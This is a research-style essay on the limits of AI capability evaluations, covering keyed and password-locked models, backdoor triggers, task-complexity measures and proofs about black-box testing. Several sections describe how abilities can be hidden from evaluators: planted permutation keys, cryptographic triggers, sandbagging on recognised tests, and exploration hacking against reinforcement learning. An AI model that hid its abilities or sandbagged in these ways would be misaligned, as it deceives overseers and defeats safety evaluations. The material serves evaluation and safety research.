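Some evidence suggests that random changes to a large model's weights can improve its performance. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports that many small random changes to a large pretrained model's weights improve its performance on some task, while such changes are extremely rare in small models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 random changes to the weights of each of 18 models, then retested the 20 best for each model on a second set of problems. On grade-school math, some of the 20 still helped in 12 of the models, and on average one in five did.

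The interpretation is disputed. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's output scores, then selected and voted among the results. On most reasoning tasks this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. The gains may therefore come from varied answers and good selection rather than from better models with similar weights. Small changes to every weight are also very different from moving a few components to other layers, so we can learn little about keys from either result.

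A better reason to doubt accidents is that a keyed ability needs a cause. In a tiered model, training builds the Spanish into the keyed arrangement step by step. Nothing in ordinary training rewards any arrangement except the one in use, so a short key that happened to unlock working virology would be an extraordinary coincidence. (A long one is less surprising. Guo and colleagues rearranged innocently trained image classifiers to do a second task, but with a permutation so long that the ability may have come from the permutation itself.)

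The experiments don't settle whether someone could deliberately add a key to a finished model. The attempt to repair an ordinary model after applying a key used one small model and trained only the movable weights, so more extensive retraining might work better. If it did, anyone who could afford to retrain a downloaded model could plant a key, and a developer that trusts its own pretraining team could no longer be sure that copies passed on by others were free of one.

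### Since June 2026

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no larger tiered model and no independent replication or attack. The model card from McGill-NLP lists eight tiered models, the smallest with about 20 million weights and the largest still with 650 million. TLM-70M comes with its key, and the group trained an otherwise identical model without one, so anyone testing an attack or a detection method can check the result against a known answer. Tse and colleagues wrote in November that cryptographic ways of controlling who can run or modify an open model are promising but have not been demonstrated at frontier scale.

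The closest later work on permutations in language models, *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026), shows that an attacker can store malware in the order of a model's components without changing what the model computes, and that a defender can erase it by shuffling the order again. Wood and Stringer's shuffle displaces every weight, whereas Gilkarov and Dubin's left about 40 percent in place. Such a complete shuffle should also disable a tiered model's key, because the key identifies heads and units by position. A platform that distributes models could shuffle every file it receives, but this would stop only a key holder who has no copy of the original files, and whoever planted the ability will usually have kept one.

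A rival design for access control would make an evaluator's work easier. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to a model and direct most of what it learns about each restricted subject into one of them. The developer can then restrict the model by removing a module. They trained models with up to 5 billion weights, including one with 800 million for which they used real papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Without the relevant module, that model performed about as poorly on a subject as a model that had never trained on it, and was about as hard to teach that subject with a short fine-tuning run.

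If a developer published only the restricted version of a modular model, most of the sensitive ability would be absent from the files, whereas a tiered model's files contain the ability and anyone with the key can use it. The modular design requires the developer to withhold part of the model from the public and send it to authorized users separately, which El Feghali and colleagues wanted to avoid. In the 800-million-weight model of Roland and colleagues, each module has about 49 million weights.

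## Whether an ability sits in the weights or in the key

If a model hides an ability whenever some change to its weights would produce that ability, then every model hides every ability its architecture can support. Subtracting the public model's weights from those of any other model of the same shape gives an edit that turns the public model into the other one. This works even if the public model's weights are random numbers.

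An ability is *reachable* if some transformation of the weights produces it, and *latent* only if the weights already support it, so that a little added information brings it out. The difference matters when deciding whether to release a model. At 16 bits per weight, an edit that changes all of Inkling takes up almost two terabytes. Anyone who could supply such an edit to turn Inkling into a virology model would already have a virology model, so the release would give them nothing. Someone with a six-kilobyte key would gain from the release, because the key is useless without the published weights.

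### Reordering one network into another

Permuting a model's weights adds no new values, but it can give the model an ability it didn't already have. Guo and colleagues showed this with two image classifiers, each trained on a different task. They used a matching algorithm to reorder the first network's weights to be as close as possible to the second's. The reordered network contained only values learned from the first task, yet it did the second task almost as well as a network trained on it.

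| What the network learned | Score on CIFAR-10 after reordering (%) | Score on house numbers after reordering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | – | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects in 100 categories) | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| House numbers | 91.5 | – |
| Traffic signs | 89.5 | 93.5 |
| The tested task itself, without reordering | 93.4 | 97.9 |

The method works because layers of the same shape tend to contain a similar spread of values, not because a traffic-sign network has a hidden ability to recognize frogs and airplanes. Suppose three weights in the first network are 0.31, −0.12 and 0.05, and the corresponding weights in the second are 0.04, 0.29 and −0.10. Reordering the first three as 0.05, 0.31 and −0.12 roughly reproduces the second three. With tens of thousands of weights to choose from, there is nearly always a close match.

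The permutation therefore carries the information. One of the network's layers has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights, which can stand in about 10^152,336 different orders. Picking out one of them takes some 506,000 bits, or 13.7 bits per weight. Simply writing down the second network's weights at 13 bits each would take less space. (A cruder permutation would also have worked, since the algorithm rounded the weights to two decimals before matching them, but its length would still grow with the number of weights.)

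Guo and colleagues ran this experiment to test whether an inspector could detect a hidden network by searching for any permutation that scores well on a suspected task. An inspector who treated 90 percent on CIFAR-10 as proof would wrongly flag the CIFAR-100 network, which contained no hidden network but reached 90.6 percent. A network deliberately trained to do both tasks, one in each arrangement, reached 92.8 percent, which leaves little room for a threshold between the two.

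In the matching experiment, an algorithm with access to a finished CIFAR-10 network worked out the permutation without changing the weights. Training a TrojanNet or a tiered model instead changes the weights under a fixed permutation, so the ability goes into the weights.

An evaluator who doesn't know a model's history can instead use the length of the key to judge where an ability sits. If a TrojanNet's key is a 256-bit seed for the program that generates the permutation, it can select at most 2^256 of the roughly 2^506,000 possible orders of that one layer. If someone chose the seed after the weights were finished, they would have essentially no chance of finding one that reproduced a second network. So if such a short key works, the weights must contain most of the ability.

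### Measuring what has to be added

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define this idea precisely in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They wanted to test the claim that language models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface.

In their terms, a task T consists of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target:

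C(T_δ) = the smallest length of P such that P scores at least δ on T.

The *conditional* complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program when it may also read the model's weights θ. The weights are free, but everything else that the program contains counts toward its length. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

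By this measure, an ability doesn't count as latent if the edit replaces the whole model. The program has to include the edit, so it is as long as the new model, and having the old weights doesn't shorten it. The same is true of the long permutations in the matching experiment. But with a short key, the program needs only the key and a few lines of code to make the swaps, so the conditional complexity is low and the ability counts as latent.

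The definition does not depend on how hard the program is to find. C(T_δ | θ) is the same for someone who has the key and for an evaluator who has never heard of it. No one can compute it in general, so researchers can only report the length of the shortest program they have found, which is an upper bound.

To find short programs, Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote Python scripts that adapt a model to a task. They counted everything in a script toward its length except the standard libraries it calls. Some scripts contained a compressed prompt, others compressed training examples, and others an adapter. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

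A script with training examples can describe an edit to a model's weights very compactly. Fine-tuning may change every weight, but anyone with the same examples and procedure can reproduce the result. The training data for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, came to about 30 million bits. The smallest model tested has 3 billion weights, so describing the change at just one bit per weight would take a hundred times as many bits.

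Without help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. Half a kilobyte is far too little to teach a model English and arithmetic, so the weights must already have contained most of what the task requires, which an evaluator relying on the unaided score would have missed.

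The team also compared models at different stages of training. For Olmo3-7B with random weights, the best program they found reached 1.1 percent on GSM8K. A long enough program could contain a fully trained model, so this low score reflects a limit of the search. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6 percent but needed about 5 million bits. After post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score.

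The 3-billion-weight model, SmolLM3, needed far longer programs after pretraining. Its GSM8K score kept rising until the programs reached about 50 billion bits, roughly the length of all its weights written at 16 bits each. The best known program for the last part of the improvement was therefore no shorter than a replacement model. Post-training raised the top score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent and again made long programs unnecessary.

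The post-training data for both models included the benchmarks' training sets, so post-training may have added some of the measured ability rather than only uncovering what the pretrained models already had. This matters less to someone evaluating a finished model, since the ability is in the released weights either way.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I(T_δ; θ) to judge open releases. If it is low for a dangerous task, publishing the weights doesn't make the task much easier. They cannot measure it, because that would require knowing C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that does the task without any model. A developer with a comparative threshold, like the one Thinking Machines used for Inkling, could instead compare the task's conditional complexity given the new model with its conditional complexity given the best model already public. Experiments can estimate both,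 but the estimates are upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound.

### Telling eliciting from teaching

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, it may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. The final score doesn't show which happened, but the speed of learning can help distinguish them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) convert that speed into a number of bits in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

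Their measure relies on reading a model's loss as a code length. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one in eight, it takes 3 bits to tell someone with the same model what the answer is. Let ℓ_i be the loss on the i-th training example, measured just before the model trains on it. Let n be the number of examples and L_test the finished model's average loss on fresh ones. The excess description length is then

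EDL = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) − n × L_test.

The sum is the message length needed to convey all the answers while the model is still learning. The subtracted term is the length needed to convey the same number of new answers with the finished model. The difference is the information the model absorbed from the examples and can use on new ones.

Suppose two models each start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and end at 0.5 after training on 100 examples. The first stays at 3 bits for the first five examples, then drops to 0.5, so its total loss during training is 5 × 3 + 95 × 0.5 = 62.5 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.5 leaves an excess of 12.5 bits. The second improves steadily, averaging 1.75 bits per answer, so its excess is 175 − 50 = 125 bits. Both models have the same loss before and after training, but the second needed ten times as much information.

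One of the paper's toy models shows how so little can be enough. In it, a learner already knows eight ways to respond to a question but not which one the task calls for. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". If all eight answers differ, one example rules out the other seven. The learner gains 3 bits and makes no more mistakes, so the excess stays at 3 bits however many examples follow. The example works much like a key, because it selects a way of responding that the learner already knows.

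Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to rise at first when a model is learning something new, because some new questions will concern concepts that its training examples haven't yet covered. If a task involves 50 separate concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all. When training only elicits an ability the model already has, they expect the excess to fall from the start. They warn that learning an answer format can obscure this difference early on, and recommend measuring only the answer itself.

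Experiments support the distinction. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a related skill cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026), which applies the measure across several model families, finds that when the ability is already present, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance.

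The small number of weights that need training also suggests that much of the ability is already in the model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters take up 1,600 bits, plus a short seed to identify them.

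Randomly chosen parameters can work because many different settings of the weights can do a task. By analogy, a random line through a point in a room will probably hit a target elsewhere in the room if the target is a large flat sheet. If the target is a thin wire, the line will almost surely miss, but a random plane through the point will probably cut it. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect in spaces with far more dimensions, where success goes from very unlikely to very likely over a narrow range of search dimensions. The paper proposes a formula for where this happens, but tests only one small pretrained language model. A sharp threshold is a problem for an evaluator with a small budget, because a search just below it can fail completely without any sign that a slightly larger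 one would succeed.

Bringing out an ability sometimes requires no training. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of a 4-billion-weight base model with that of its post-trained version. They translated the average difference into the coordinates of a 14-billion-weight base model and added it at every layer as that model ran, with its strength tuned on separate questions. The larger model's score on a set of math exam questions rose from 61.1 to 71.3 percent, above the 67.8 percent of its own post-trained version. Gains were larger in models that already showed more of the ability, so the method probably amplified an existing ability.

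Balasubramanian and colleagues call an ability latent if prompting or this kind of steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. A keyed ability does not fit this scheme. In the biography model of El Feghali and colleagues, neither prompting nor fine-tuning brought out the hidden facts without the key. The public configuration therefore lacks the ability if we judge by its response to training, but the ability may well be latent if we judge by the shortest program that produces it, because that program can use the key. Evaluators can measure the response to training, but a release decision may depend on how short that program is.

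Excess description length also misses memorized facts, because it counts only what carries over to new examples. If the correct labels are random, a model can memorize every one and still do no better on fresh labels, so the expected excess is zero. The invented biographies are much the same, since only the general form of the answer carries over from one person to the next. Measuring how many such facts a model has memorized requires a more direct count.

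### Counting keys and facts

A key is a list of k swaps among N units. To count the possible keys, choose the 2k units that will move, then count the ways to pair them up. The result is

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2^k × k!).

With 8 units and 2 swaps, there are 70 ways to choose 4 units and 3 ways to pair them, which makes 210 keys. Identifying one takes log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits. Writing down 4 unit numbers at 3 bits each would take 12 bits, but some of those bits would record the irrelevant order of the swaps and of the units within each swap.

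El Feghali and colleagues apply this formula to heads and units separately and add the results, which gives the roughly 6 kilobytes (about 48,000 bits) for their 180-million-weight model.

The biographies contain about 39 bits of facts per person, or some 15,600 bits for all 400 people, assuming the reader already has the lists of names, professions and hobbies. An age between 22 and 85 takes 6 bits. A profession takes about 7.2 bits on average, less than the 8.6 bits for a free choice among 400, because no two people share one. A hobby takes another 7.2 bits. A salary, which can be any whole number of dollars from 25,000 to 425,000, takes 18.6 bits.

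The key is longer than the facts, so its length alone cannot show that the facts are in the weights. Someone could encode the biographies in the choice of swaps and then read them back from the list without using the model.

El Feghali and colleagues drew the key at random before any training and never changed it, so it could not have contained anything about the 400 invented people. Training added those facts by changing the weights.

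One shouldn't read much into the exact ratio of 48,000 to 15,600. The paper's timing test lists only 880 swaps for a model of this size, which would take roughly 20,000 bits by the same formula. Both 48,000 and 20,000 may also overstate how much information the key contains. If a program drew the swaps from a short seed, as programs usually do, the seed and the program are enough to recreate the list. The key would then really be only as long as the seed, far below 15,600 bits, and too short to hold the facts.

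The movable weights had more than enough capacity to store the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li found in controlled experiments that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight (*Physics of Language Models*, 2025). At that rate, 5 percent of 180 million weights could hold about 18 million bits, more than a thousand times what the biographies require.

El Feghali and colleagues found that an adapter of about 3 megabytes improved Spanish roughly as much as their keyed configuration did. The adapter file has to contain the Spanish itself, while the key, at a few kilobytes, only has to point to weights that already contain it. A smaller adapter might have worked, but even a list of the 5,000 most common Spanish words is longer than the key.

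### What a short key can hide

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Secrecy is perfect if someone who intercepts the encrypted text learns nothing about the message, no matter how powerful her computer is. Suppose there are 1,000 possible messages but only 100 keys. The interceptor can try every key and rule out all but at most 100 messages.

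In a keyed model, the published weights correspond to the encrypted text and the hidden ability to the message. An inspector with unlimited computing power could apply every possible key and run a capability evaluation on each resulting model. If the ability takes many more bits to describe than the key, an innocent model is very unlikely to contain a key that works. For example, if the ability takes 10,000 bits to describe, keys are 256 bits long, and each key gives an unrelated model, the chance that any key produces the ability by luck is roughly 2^256 / 2^10,000, which is effectively zero. Finding a working key would therefore show that someone had planted the ability. So an ability larger than its key can stay hidden only from an inspector with limited computing power.

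With a long key, the argument no longer works. The matching experiment shows that networks with nothing hidden in them also have long permutations that give them new abilities, so finding such a permutation doesn't prove that the ability was in the weights. The biographies are a borderline case. If the key contains more bits than the facts, Shannon's condition allows perfect secrecy but doesn't establish it. The unusually small units in the tiered models already reveal something about the key. An inspector with unlimited computing power could also use the model's English as a clue, because the correct key produces a model that writes well and nearly all other keys would damage the model.

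Real inspectors can test only a limited number of keys, and whoever hides an ability can choose a key with that limit in mind. If a TrojanNet's key were a password from a trillion possibilities and each took one chip one second to test, 10,000 chips could test them all in a little over three years, which is expensive but possible. A random 256-bit seed is just as easy to store, but testing every possible seed would take the same chips vastly longer than the age of the universe.

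No one has proved that trying every key is the best an inspector can do. Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether *any* permutation gives a network a certain ability is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. But this result concerns the hardest cases, and the answer is often yes for innocent networks. An inspector needs to know whether a *short* key exists, which the proof doesn't cover.

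## Why a low test score is not an upper bound

An evaluator who can't search for keys still has the test score. A sceptic can argue in four steps that the score puts no limit on what a key might unlock:

1. A test scores one configuration of the weights, the public one.
2. Another configuration of the same weights can do arbitrarily better on the tested task.
3. The evaluator doesn't know which rearrangement, if any, leads to that configuration.
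4. So the score does not limit the keyed ability.

### What supports each premise

By definition, a test measures one configuration of a model. Evaluators who also fine-tune the model, as Thinking Machines did, measure a few more configurations, but each result still applies only to the weights they ran.

The evidence that another configuration can do arbitrarily better is uneven. The only proof comes from Cai and colleagues and covers wide networks with one hidden layer and one input. One version holds even when the outgoing weights are random numbers in positive and negative pairs. For any chosen continuous function, a wide enough network very probably has an arrangement of these weights that comes close to it, after a final shift and rescaling of the output. The proof approximates the function by a staircase and builds each step from four pairs of units. Rearranging can't discard any weights,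 so the proof also has to make the leftover units cancel out. Here too the arrangement carries the information about the function, so the theorem doesn't show that a short key can unlock anything.

The evidence for short keys is experimental. Guo and colleagues showed that a TrojanNet can hold two different kinds of task. One arrangement of a ResNet-50's weights estimated house numbers as a quantity, and another sorted pictures of objects into categories. The two arrangements scored 95.7 and 94.7 percent, compared with 95.8 and 94.5 percent for networks trained on a single task. For language models, the evidence comes from the tiered models of El Feghali and colleagues, which have at most 650 million weights.

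"Arbitrarily" goes well beyond these results. Nobody has shown a language model that fails a hard professional task in its public configuration and does it well with a key. Both configurations must also fit in the same weights, so the model's size and amount of training limit the keyed ability whatever the test score is. For example, a short key could not give a model with 180 million weights the abilities of a competent virologist.

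A developer that built a key into a model can apply it and test the result like any other model. Other evaluators may not know whether the model has a key. The experiments show that some models have a second, much more capable configuration, so a low score alone doesn't put an upper limit on a model's abilities. But the experiments give no reason to think that a particular model has such a configuration.

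### What repeated failures establish

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with unknown probability p on inputs drawn at random from some collection. The probability that it fails all of m independent tests is (1 − p)^m, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds roughly 3/m. So m failures with no successes rule out success rates above that level with 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 1 percent after 300 failures and 0.57 percent after failures on all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

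Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it, although it can overstate how often a side effect occurs. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. An AI evaluation with poor elicitation is like a large trial in which nobody asked patients about their symptoms, because both can miss what they are testing for.

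A low rate can still matter when a model has many users. Suppose one input in a million triggers a dangerous behavior. The chance that 100,000 random tests include at least one trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

If one request in a million contains the trigger, an evaluator would need about 3 million tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, whereas a service that answers 100 million requests would receive it about a hundred times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to narrow this gap by forecasting deployment failures from far fewer tests. It scores each query's risk on a continuous scale and extrapolates from the highest score, which grows predictably with the number of queries.

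Evaluators often test each step of a multi-step task from a prepared starting point, because complete successes are too rare to count. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a record with no successes establishes about a long series of attempts. If an agent fails ten tests at each of a task's four steps, evaluators can rule out, with 97.5 percent confidence, that it succeeds more than about 9 percent of the time at every step. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing the task then stays below 1 percent for at least 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, that bound holds for only 10 attempts.

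Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before and whatever tools or memory it has. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests do not check it.

A keyed model can violate the assumption completely, because nobody measured its success rates. Each test has some chance of hitting a rare trigger, because the trigger is an input, but no input can apply a key to the weights. The trigger rate in the formula above is therefore exactly zero, and testers would never see the keyed behavior, even if they ran 100,000 tests or tried every possible prompt. More tests tighten only the limit on the public configuration's success rate.

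### Theorems about black-box testing

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves theorems about rare triggers. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that contains an internal switch. The two models answer identically except on trigger inputs, where their answers differ completely. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in real use. L is how much worse the average outcome is on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

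Suppose an evaluator draws m test inputs at random and estimates the average harm in real use. In the worse of the two cases, her average error is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The probability that no test hits a trigger is at least (1 − ε)^m. In that case, both models give the same answers, and the evaluator has to guess which one she has. She will be wrong half the time on average, and a wrong guess puts her estimate off by at least half of δL, the true difference between the models. If triggers make up one in a million test inputs (ε) and a tenth of real ones (δ), L is 1, and she runs 100,000 tests (m), her expected error is at least 2.3 percentage points.

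An evaluator might choose each prompt based on the previous answers. Srivastava proves that this doesn't help find a trigger if a suitable random function has scattered the triggers over all possible inputs. The minimum error is then (εL / 4) × (1 − mε). This is a much weaker result, because the scattering makes triggers just as rare in real use as in testing. The evaluator probably won't find a trigger, but with the same numbers as before, the minimum error is only about two parts in ten million.

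Srivastava also calculates how many random tests are needed to detect a trigger. At a trigger rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives 2,996 tests for a 95 percent chance of detection. Srivastava describes this number as necessary in the theorem but proves only that it is sufficient. The difference hardly matters for rare triggers, since the exact minimum here is 2,995.

The most worrying theorem shows that every input in real use can contain a trigger, even though triggers are practically impossible to find in testing. It assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Such a function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Each input to the model has two parts, x and π, and the unsafe behavior begins when f(π) = x. Someone with the secret can find a matching π for any x, and so can turn every input into a trigger.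 An evaluator with realistic computing power who can only query the model has a negligible chance of finding one.

As Srivastava acknowledges, the construction fails if the evaluator can compute f, because she can pick any π and calculate the matching x. The model must compute f to check its inputs, so anyone who downloads the weights also has f in some form. The construction therefore threatens black-box tests of closed models much more than tests of open ones.

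Another theorem states that an evaluator can estimate harm accurately if a probe can detect the switch inside the model. Its proof contains an algebra error. Suppose one input in ten is a trigger, the probe is right 90 percent of the time, and the harm is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The supposedly unbiased estimate of the harm on triggers then averages 0.56 instead of 1.

These results all concern worst cases, and Srivastava warns that they do not show that ordinary models behave this way. They also cover only triggers in the input. The first bound extends to a key if we treat "key applied or not" as part of the input. The tests never apply the key, so ε is zero and the minimum error is δL / 4 for any number of tests, where δ is now the share of real use that involves the key. The proof still holds if the public configuration answers exactly as a model without a key would. El Feghali and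 colleagues observed something close to this for the invented biographies, but they caution that larger models may leak in new ways.

### Why better elicitation doesn't close the gap

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, show that a low score can be misleading even when it stays low under repeated attempts to raise it. They tested eight methods for removing knowledge of hazardous biology from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The method that best balanced removal against general usefulness cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 70 to 26 percent, about the level of guessing. They then tried five attacks through the model's input, and the best raised the score only to 28 percent, so an evaluator limited to prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model's weights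 or internal activity raised the score to 66 percent.

Stronger attacks like these raise the lower bound on what a model can do, but no evaluator can try every possible attack. Che and colleagues point out that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. That count does not include possible changes to the weights.

Measurements of conditional task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the help of the weights, are also one-sided. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a half-kilobyte program for grade-school math, which shows only that the complexity of reaching its score is at most half a kilobyte. For a dangerous ability, a release decision requires a lower bound, an assurance that no short program reaches the score.

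No general procedure can compute conditional task complexity. Running every program, starting with the shortest, until one reaches the score can fail because some programs never finish, and no general method can distinguish those from programs that are merely slow. An evaluator who has found a working program of 5,000 bits may therefore never learn whether a shorter one that is still running would also have worked.

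The main practical obstacle is the number of possible programs, rather than uncomputability. An evaluator could reasonably ignore any program that takes more than a month to run, since few attackers would wait longer, and the search would then be finite. It would still be hopeless, because there are about 10^1,312 different programs of 4,358 bits, the length of the half-kilobyte program. The theorem does not rule out proving a limit for one particular model, perhaps one designed to make such a proof possible, but nobody has a method for doing this for models trained in the usual way.

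### The case for relying on tests anyway

People often rely on empirical tests without demanding proof. Doctors prescribe drugs, for example, even though clinical trials can't exclude every rare side effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* defends AI evaluations on similar grounds, arguing that a test supports claims in proportion to its statistical power, which one can calculate in advance. If the question is whether a model produces harmful output on 1 percent or 0.5 percent of prompts, then finding no harmful output on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong evidence, measured in bits, as finding a single harmful output.

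Skilled testing can be much more informative than a large number of prompts. If a red-team campaign would succeed 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to cut the odds as much, if a dangerous model responded harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one to one in 2,000.

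Even when a skilled prompting campaign fails, that is no evidence against a key, because the campaign is equally likely to fail whether or not a key exists. But a defender of testing can appeal to what the developer knows about the model's training. Every short key known to work came from training designed around it, and random swaps in a finished Qwen model only made it worse. A developer that knows it did no such training can treat a hidden key as very unlikely before running any tests.

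Testing and the developer's knowledge of training cover different risks. Suppose, for illustration, that testing leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that the public model has the dangerous ability, and that the developer's knowledge leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance that a key exists to unlock it. The chance that at least one is true is at most 11 in 10,000. The sceptic's argument doesn't raise this figure, because it shows only that hidden configurations are possible. More testing can reduce the first chance but not the second.

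This is a good argument for anyone who really has that knowledge. How much it helps in practice depends on who might have hidden the ability.

If the developer is the suspect, the party describing the training has a motive to mislead. A regulator may still think a hidden key is unlikely, because hiding one in a large model would probably involve several employees, any of whom could report it. The test score does not support that judgement, which rests on how people and companies are likely to behave.

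An insider poses a different problem because the developer may be honest but wrong about what the model can do. In Guo and colleagues' scenario, the inspector can be the company's own security team, which even knows what secret task to look for. The value of the developer's knowledge then depends on how closely other employees check the training code and data. The known methods of planting a key require data for the hidden ability and extra training passes with the weights rearranged, both of which a careful colleague could find.

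A company that fine-tunes a supplier's base model may know all of its own fine-tuning data but nothing about the pretraining. There seems to be no published test of whether the company's fine-tuning would disable any key.

The model can't choose a key, but it might recognize an evaluation and fail on purpose. Its failures would then not be independent, and the rule of three requires independent tests. If a model concludes once that someone is testing it and then fails everything, 300 failures reflect a single decision and count as only one independent failure, which rules out only success rates above 95 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds that when one such strategy governs all of a model's answers, combining many tests can't yield more information than the strategy allows.

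Knowing how the model was trained is also less reassuring about sandbagging than about keys, because sandbagging could emerge without anyone training for it. However, a sandbagging model's ability is present in the public configuration, so an evaluator may be able to bring it out with better prompts or some fine-tuning.

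## What experiments on locked and sandbagging models show about recovering hidden abilities

Evaluators fine-tune a model to try to bring out any ability it already has. With an ordinary model, they can't check whether this worked, because nobody knows the best the model can do. Researchers therefore build models with an ability they can switch on and off, try to recover it without the switch, and compare the result with the model's performance when the ability is switched on.

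### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locking in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to do their best on a task when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The tasks were writing code, solving competition math problems, explaining why a program is wrong, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability itself, as a French dictionary would for translating French words, doesn't count. The ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt.

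Fine-tuning on good worked examples unlocked these models with very little data. On the three tasks with long answers, a single example, repeated many times, often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is one of four letters and so carries at most 2 bits of information.

Training a locked model on 512 examples from one area also unlocked its abilities in other areas. In math, this worked as well as training on examples from every area. Training on code unlocked math and vice versa. The effect persisted when each area had its own password, though locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with. Training on one MMLU subject unlocked others to varying degrees.

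The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, for which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because nobody can write good examples for a model whose ability exceeds everyone else's.

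These locks were also fairly fragile. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on a few of the *weak* model's answers slightly raised its score, which should not happen if the lock is sound. To test whether locks added late in training are unusually easy to remove, the researchers trained small models, with 18 million weights, to apply chains of simple functions to short lists of digits. Models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data as it did for models locked later by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a naturally hidden ability may be harder to recover than one they had just trained into a model, and that they did not model a developer who works to defeat fine-tuning.

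### When nobody can supply good answers

An evaluator who has no good examples can still use reinforcement learning if she can recognize a correct answer. The model tries problems, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

In each of 50 rounds, Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model answer 640 problems, then trained it on 64 of its best answers. The model recovered most of its hidden ability on code and code critiques. It recovered less of its math ability because the weak model it had learned to imitate almost never solved a problem, leaving few correct answers to reinforce. If a locked model solves one problem in 1,000, a round of 640 attempts has a 53 percent chance of containing no correct answer. If it solves one in 100,000, there is a 73 percent chance that all 50 rounds together contain none.

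A model could keep an ability hidden during reinforcement learning by never trying the answers that training would reinforce. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained reasoning models to do this on selected tasks in biosecurity and AI research. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none scores above average, so there is nothing to reinforce. The locked models resisted this training on the selected tasks while performing normally on related ones.

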